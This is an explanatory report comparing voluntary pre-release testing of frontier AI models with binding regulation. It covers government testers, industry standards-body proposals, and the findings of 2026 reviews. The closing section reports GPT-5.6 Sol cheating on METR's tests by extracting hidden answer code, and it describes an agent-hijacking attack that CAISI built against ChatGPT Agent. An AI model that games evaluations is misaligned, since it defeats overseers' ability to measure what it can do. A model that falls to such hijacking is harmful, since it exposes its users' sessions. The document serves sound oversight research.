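# Voluntary pre-release review of frontier AI models compared with binding regulation

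## What pre-release review is and why membership matters

In pre-release review, someone other than the developer tests an AI model before the developer releases it widely. The reviewer may be a government laboratory, a private auditor or an industry-funded body. Reviewers mostly test whether the model could help a user break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon.

American and British government testers already review models before release for several of the largest developers, but only because those developers agreed to it. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies proposed more permanent arrangements. Hassabis proposed a standards body, an organisation that writes test methods and safety requirements and may also run the tests. Developers would at first submit models to it voluntarily. How much this improves safety depends heavily on who takes part, because a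 developer that stays out can release an equally capable model with no outside testing.

### Models, weights and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available, but the exact threshold varies. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposes calling a model "Frontier-class" once it reaches set scores on a regularly updated group of benchmarks. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking could therefore meet Hassabis's definition without meeting the NSA's.

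A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it chooses. Users send requests and get answers, and the developer can refuse a request, ban a user or switch the model off. According to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, Anthropic switched off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to them, and Anthropic blocked everyone to be sure of complying.

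The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy or retrain the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. The US government's testing unit has assessed the model, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The unit did not need Z.ai's permission, but whatever it found, it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

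"Release" can also refer to several different stages. A developer normally begins by using a new model internally. It may then give access to a few trusted partners, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure, and later open the model to the public through an app or a paid API. It may also publish the weights, which is the only one of these steps it cannot undo. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing and built Fable 5 to bring many of the same abilities to the public.

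The release stage matters because review periods are counted back from it. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", so the government gets access well before the public does. Hassabis writes only of 30 days "before release". Both periods depend on a planned release date, but some of the danger may come earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging during development.

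### The government testers and their access

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had officially become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no statutory basis. In May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, lawmakers had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing but had passed none.

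CAISI relies on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

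The public sees little of this. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies. News reports also differ on which companies participate. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major US frontier developer now took part. About a month later, Engadget, citing The New York Times, named Meta as the one major developer that had not submitted its models. A Meta spokesperson said the company hoped to sign soon.

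The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British counterpart, a government body with three years' experience of testing frontier models in partnership with industry. It states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". In October 2026, The Straits Times relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, and had then dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). If the report is right, a request from Washington was enough to put Britain's early access in doubt, and UK AISI had no legal right to that access.

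### Three separate choices

People who argue about "voluntary testing" are often arguing about three things at once, and a government could settle each of them separately.

Voluntary review and binding regulation differ in whether developers must submit their models. Under a voluntary scheme, a non-member, meaning a developer that does not join or does not submit, breaks no rule. Under binding regulation, the duty applies whether or not the developer agrees, with penalties for breach. The June order is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants review to be mandatory. His American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their initial release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk's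 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Hassabis's model for the reviewing body is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that is funded by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision. Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

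That is a fair point about weapons-related tests, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, but a public reviewer can also go unchecked. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that under the June order the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. She proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, partly because they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess.

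A bad result may block a model's release, or it may leave the developer to decide what to fix. Under CAISI's agreements, the developer hears what the testers found and makes that decision itself, and NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that has the power to block releases from its first day, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Gottheimer's bill comes close. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations, though the developer could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.

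| Arrangement | Submission | Reviewer | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary | Government | Informs |
| Hassabis's standards body, at first | Voluntary | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Informs |
| Hassabis's standards body, later | Compulsory for the US market | The same body | Blocks US deployment |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Compulsory | Government (NSA) | Generally blocks until the developer acts on the recommendations |

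A law could also require developers to submit models for review but leave the result advisory. Australia's plan might work this way. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists a duty to allow independent evaluation and "significant penalties" for non-compliance, but the announced duties do not include passing the evaluation, and the government has not yet published draft legislation. Developers could also form a club and promise to hold back any model that fails its tests. That promise would bind them only while they chose to stay in the club, so even schemes with strict tests raise the question of whether participation should be compulsory.

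### From 2023 to December 2026

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including security testing before release. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, became CAISI in June 2025 and added three more companies in May 2026. Trump signed the current order on 2 June 2026, and Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July. On 3 August the White House said its voluntary testing framework was final but did not disclose it, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. At the end of September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal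 controls and outside auditors. On 10 November the Australian government announced its plan for binding rules and Gottheimer introduced his bill. On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The objection and the reply

The central objection to voluntary review is that its rules reach only those who volunteer. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, gives it in sober form: the June order may leave gaps in coverage "if major developers decline to participate". (It adds that the criteria may be too narrow and the review too short, but those faults could afflict a compulsory scheme just as easily.)

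Voluntary review may do little for public safety if some developers stay out. Suppose five developers submit their models and accept a month's delay, while another releases an unreviewed open-weight model with the same dangerous capability. A criminal who wants that capability will use the unreviewed model, so the public may be hardly any safer despite the delay. Developers who already planned to test thoroughly lose little by joining, so they are the most likely to join. This selection effect can make an agreement look more effective than it is, because the scheme gets credit for testing that would have happened anyway. The existing membership does not ease these concerns, since the five companies with CAISI agreements are all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned, and Z.ai is not among them.

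A different complaint is that members may not keep their promises. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said of a non-binding international declaration in November 2026 that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Someone who expects every signatory to keep its word could still find the coverage objection decisive.

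Supporters of voluntary review reply that the volunteers are the developers who build the most capable models. If a new danger comes with new capability, it should show up first in one of their models, where reviewers will see it. Non-members will catch up later. Defenders can use the lead time, which is the interval between the first review of a capability and the arrival of an unreviewed model that has it. The June order provides for this by setting up a clearinghouse, alongside the review, through which agencies and companies find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. It also lets the government and the developer choose partners for early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that a voluntary window "may increase the potential for earlier detection" of vulnerabilities and routes to abuse.

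Events in 2026 lend the reply some support. Axios reported that the US government intervened twice that summer over the hacking abilities of new models, first Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both companies had been in the testing programme since 2024. But two cases from one summer, both about cybersecurity, are thin evidence, and officials are more likely to notice a danger in models that developers have shown them in advance. A dangerous biological capability might well appear first elsewhere, such as in a specialised model that no one had considered frontier.

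The reply also concedes that voluntary review can only delay a capability from reaching the wrong hands. Its value therefore depends on whether members stay ahead of non-members, by how much, and whether anyone uses the delay well. A year might be enough for hospitals and water utilities to fix the weaknesses reviewers found. A few weeks probably would not be, and the delay would be even shorter if the reviews slowed members down.

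## The proposals for a frontier AI standards body

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body that would start with volunteers and later decide which frontier models developers may deploy in the American market. He published the plan on 14 July 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind. He gave up that job in August. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he is now the company's chair and intends to spend more time on policy.

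As of early December 2026, the body he described did not exist. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were instead planning an industry body without government oversight.

### Hassabis's plan, part by part

The body would choose the benchmark tests and score thresholds that make a model "Frontier-class". The developer of such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", a title Hassabis expects to carry prestige. At first the body would only encourage these labs to follow good practice, such as publishing technical details of their models and vetting key staff. Models below the thresholds, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

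The exemption protects small developers, but Hassabis wants the benchmarks "regularly updated to keep pace" with new capabilities, and a threshold that rises with the frontier is hard to reconcile with the argument about lead time. For example, reviewers might find in January that the best models can break into hospital networks unaided, and an open-weight developer might match that ability a year later. If the body had raised its thresholds in the meantime, the newcomer's model would not count as Frontier-class and nobody would have to review it, even though it could do what had worried the reviewers. Fixed thresholds for each dangerous ability would close this gap but would cover more developers every year.

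Hassabis proposes that industry provide most of the body's funding because the body would need first-rate researchers, whom the labs also want to hire, and enough computing power for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the federal government would oversee the body, as it does FINRA. Hassabis does not specify the number of seats or how members would be appointed, so it is unclear whether the independent members could outvote the companies funding the body.

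The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the National Labs, the US government's research laboratories, would help on matters of national security. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, testers would look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would also check that developers put a digital watermark on AI-generated images and that models reason in text people can read. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a tester who can follow those steps may catch a plan that isn't apparent from the final answer.

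Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter initially and dropping saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score near the maximum. At first the body would consult the labs when writing its tests. It would have the staff only later to write held-out tests, which the labs never see in advance. Keeping the tests secret guards against overfitting, where a developer tunes a model to known questions, deliberately or not, and raises its score without changing its real behaviour.

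During the voluntary stage, labs would share a model with the body up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis proposes no consequence for a bad result. He writes that once the protocol has proved "effective and robust", "formalisation could quickly follow". A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

That sequence is flawed because the proof that the protocol works would come from the period when the labs helped write the tests and decided whether to take them. Good results would therefore be hard to tell apart from the selection effect. Hassabis also doesn't say who would judge whether the protocol worked, so a lab that opposed compulsory testing could argue for years that the tests were not ready.

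If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can violate antitrust law, so the labs would probably want legal protection from the government. When Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver to let labs coordinate on safety standards, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A slowdown would also bind only the labs inside the body, so it would reduce their lead over those outside.

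Hassabis writes that the plan "could apply" to frontier models from any country, open or closed. While review is voluntary, however, a foreign lab joins only if it wants the prestige or the goodwill of American customers. Mandatory review would reach a foreign company that sells access to a closed model in the United States, because the company would lose that market if it refused. It would have much less effect on a developer that posts its weights online from another country and deploys nothing in the United States.

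### What the June order set up

President Trump had signed his executive order on voluntary testing six weeks earlier. Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides based on the classified hacking benchmark, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. If the model counts, the developer may submit it for review under conditions that protect trade secrets and guard against insider threats.

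The order's review period of up to 30 days ends when the model is released to trusted partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking for previews before public release, which is true but imprecise. If partners had a model for two months before the public did, officials could have started reviewing it three months before public release. The order has no rule for a developer that skips the partner stage.

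The classified benchmark largely avoids overfitting, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. However, agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

Section 3(c), the clause on licensing, limits what officials can do under that section but not under their other powers, so it is narrower than a ban on mandatory licences. Within weeks, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, in The Straits Times, reports that the department was concerned users might get round the safeguards, and that Anthropic eventually made changes to meet the objections. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners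 at the government's request, and officials had to approve access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of soft compliance. She argues that the programme is voluntary in name, but that a company cannot refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security. If she is right, American companies with closed models have to cooperate in practice. This strengthens the scheme among its existing members but does not extend it to companies that publish model weights from China.

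### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House kept the contents secret and would not disclose who had seen them or when companies would use the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. 高 more cautiously writes that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

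Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but Nolan's source said neither phrase had a clear definition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and various administration officials will review them, with no single agency in charge.

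During the 30 days, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees have only limited access to it. Nolan points out that this would affect internal deployment, a developer's own use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals missed. But the limits would come late if companies submit only near-finished models, because their staff may have worked with earlier versions for months before any outside review.

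The framework excludes open-weight models. Two people who attended the meeting told reporters that the administration's advisers had ruled out testing them in this round, according to 高. Nolan identifies the models that worry Washington most as open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to the American frontier. Some open-weight developers do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and some critics fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

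It is hard to tell whether anyone has used the framework. The companies' agreement on 4 August shows that they were willing to, but not that any of them has submitted a model. Even a confirmed government test after August would not prove that the framework had been used, because five companies already had testing agreements with CAISI and could have submitted the model under those.

The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise agree on little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook known only to tech companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries that the rules will be arbitrary and burdensome, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Congresswoman Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work in the open. In November she outlined a revised version of her bill,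 the FRONTIER Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

### How the federal body became SAFA

The administration considered a proposal similar to Hassabis's. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, partly in response to complaints about ad hoc decisions, proposed an independent regulator modeled on FINRA that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, also backed an industry-supported body under federal oversight, but he wanted it to verify voluntary safety audits.

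The federal plan then stalled. The details come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarizes their account at length. By their account, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but progress stopped after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the idea. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

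Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They intend to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs had first wanted a federal supervisor.

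SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors so that a developer could not simply choose a lenient one. It would also specify what the labs' earlier voluntary commitments require in practice. This could be useful because a company that has promised to test its models carefully has not said which tests it will run or which results it would consider a concern.

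The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex evaluations and want SAFA to also run its own tests. Industry insiders question CAISI's technical expertise as well as its funding, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If SAFA only accredited auditors, it would depend on what developers let those auditors see. Its own testers could build the held-out tests that Hassabis wants, but they would be judging the founders' models, presumably with the founders' money, and would have no government supervisor to support them if a founder objected to the results.

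The working group's candidates to lead the body include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. For scientific adviser, it has discussed Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Christiano's two roles illustrate a difficulty that any such body will have. Few people both understand frontier models well enough to judge them and have no ties to the developers or the existing testers.

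People familiar with the plan expect Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round of assessments, 李 writes, in part because the definition of a frontier model is still vague. SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment, and these developers could come under its standards later if their models reached the threshold. But a body without legal powers cannot assess a closed model if its developer refuses, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety. He wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. If the reports are right, SAFA will start with three companies that already submit models to the government, so its first round would make existing reviews more thorough but barely extend their coverage.

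Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that SAFA will bring in outsiders on terms the incumbents wrote and so become a barrier to entry. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety organisation of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to answer public concern.

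SAFA does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026. The September reports describe a plan with no confirmed chief executive, no membership rules and no decision on testing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls, which probably helped to win over Meta and Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the outcome as a continued self-regulatory framework.

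The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* has four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack systems on their own. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories add that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

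The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, CNA reported. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding".

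The auditor's deadline therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. The more serious weakness is that the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with undemanding controls could get a clean report. However, the accord reaches further than a 30-day review because it applies during training, when staff may already be using a model that no outsider has seen, and because it includes Meta.

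### Amodei, Altman and the Paris call

Hassabis and Amodei disagree largely about timing. Hassabis wants the tests shown to be reliable before anyone can block a release, whereas Amodei, as Axios reported, wants a federal agency with that power from its first day. Immature tests will stop some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through, which is a reason to wait. But under Hassabis's plan, nobody would have the authority to stop dangerous models that arrive before the tests mature. Amodei warns that AI could change beyond recognition in the years Congress needs to pass a law, according to 高. That supports acting quickly but counts against his proposal, since an agency with power to block releases would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

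Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, first proposes giving outside evaluators permanent access to a developer's work so that they can verify its safety measures. This needs no law, and Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, promising evaluators "employee-level access" in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. Such evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use without a launch deadline. Amodei also asks the frontier labs to coordinate on common safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate with each other. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find and to use the tests to study their competitors.

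OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants to reach a single national standard through the states. California, New York, Illinois and other states would pass similar laws, and Congress would then adopt the shared content for the whole country. Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides the states' safety laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as they are.

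Altman's latest proposal, written with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, applies well before release. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would prioritize monitorability, or how well people can track what a model is doing. Common standards would also keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones, but only if the careless ones adopted them.

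Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute during training, but it depends on the choice of text and on how a model divides that text into pieces, so labs would have to standardise both before comparing results. Two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in how well they hack, so the measure could show that a developer was near the frontier without showing what its model could do.

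Another voluntary scheme, the Paris call for AI safety and security, appeared in November. Martin-Bariteau criticised this declaration for lacking regulators to follow it up. Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI have now joined the Paris call, the accord, the plan for SAFA and the CAISI agreements, which is consistent with voluntary schemes repeatedly attracting the developers most inclined to accept review.

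The table compares the schemes as they stood in early December 2026. A dash marks a point that the published accounts leave open.

| Scheme | Who reviews | Who is covered | How long | After a failed test or bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Five developers that signed | — | Developer decides what to fix |
| June order and August framework | Federal officials; the NSA director decides which models qualify | Closed models above a classified threshold, if the developer opts in | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No set consequence |
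| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Standards body with federal agencies and National Labs | Frontier-class models, open or closed, if submitted | Up to 30 days before release | No set consequence |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The same | Frontier-class models for the US market | — | No deployment in the US market |
| SAFA (planned) | Outside testers; SAFA's own role undecided | Membership undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside at first | — | — |
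| White House accord | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | Six signatories | Continuing, with no wait before release | Company fixes the problem under its board committee |
| Paris call | Some independent testing | Ten companies | — | Company shuts the system down if things go wrong; enforcement unclear |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Third parties with permanent access | Anthropic, by its own commitment | Continuing | — |
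| Amodei's federal agency (proposed) | Federal agency | Frontier developers, by law | — | Agency can block release |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds (proposed) | — | Developers of increasingly capable models | Before each capability threshold | Developer does not go past the threshold |

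## What a review can find in thirty days

An outside tester can find a faulty safeguard within days, early enough for the developer to repair it before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did so with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The 22 days from access to release would fit within the month that Hassabis and the June order allow.

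Working out how dangerous a model is can be much harder. In June, METR could not say how capable one model was because the model cheated so often. UK AISI spent five months building a test that it expected no model released in 2026 to pass, but two OpenAI models passed it in every run they completed.

### From submission to result

Besides a version with its safeguards removed, testers ask for others that show how well the safeguards work. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous material. OpenAI gave SecureBio one version with the biological classifiers switched off, a "railfree" version with neither kind of biological safeguard, and versions with all safeguards switched on.

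With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The fully protected versions had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been safe anyway, but the fix mattered in case somebody got past the classifiers.

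For its review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a railfree version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a set-up guide for outside assessors, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR had access to the models through an API, so it could send them tasks but not examine their weights.

Hacking tests often begin with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must take over in many linked steps. OpenAI describes one UK AISI exercise in which the instructions named the networks the model was allowed to attack and several systems it was not. UK AISI switched off the classifiers and gave the model live internet access so that it could download tools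 as a human attacker would.

Biological and chemical tests rely more on questions, because testers cannot ask a model to prove its ability by producing a weapon. Some systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But a high score does not show that a beginner with the model's help could do the laboratory work. To test autonomy, testers give a model long tasks to complete alone and check how far it gets and whether it stays within its instructions.

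The developer usually decides whether the results cross a threshold that it wrote itself. OpenAI uses levels called High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate groups of tests for several of them. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for hacking after it built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI wrote that the model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

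When Astra reached Critical, OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised action by the model itself, and it released the model in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same level two months later, and OpenAI released it too. "Critical" is therefore closer to a requirement for more protection than to a finding that a model is too dangerous to sell.

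The developer normally sees the results first and may influence what others are told. OpenAI's legal and communications teams reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The British government can also see results before the public, as the prime minister did with UK AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

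The first reading of a result is sometimes wrong, and a team with a fixed deadline could easily stop before finding the mistake. In July 2025 CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites.

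### Three reviews from 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. UK AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and published its results after the announcement. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

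The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts show that the model could complete the attack but not how reliably, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

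The simulated company had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and declined to say whether it could break into well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

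UK AISI did not describe any change that Anthropic made because of the review. It advised organisations that might be attacked to update software regularly, control access and keep good logs. It also said its future tests would need defended networks, because the best models would soon do too well on undefended ones for the results to tell them apart.

METR published its review of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before general release. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and fits a curve to the results. The chance of success is roughly 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))), where *t* is the time a skilled person needs and *a* and *b* come from the data. The horizon is then e^(*a*/*b*). For a strong model, this estimate depends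 heavily on a few long tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's test tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same set-up, and METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
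|---|---|---|
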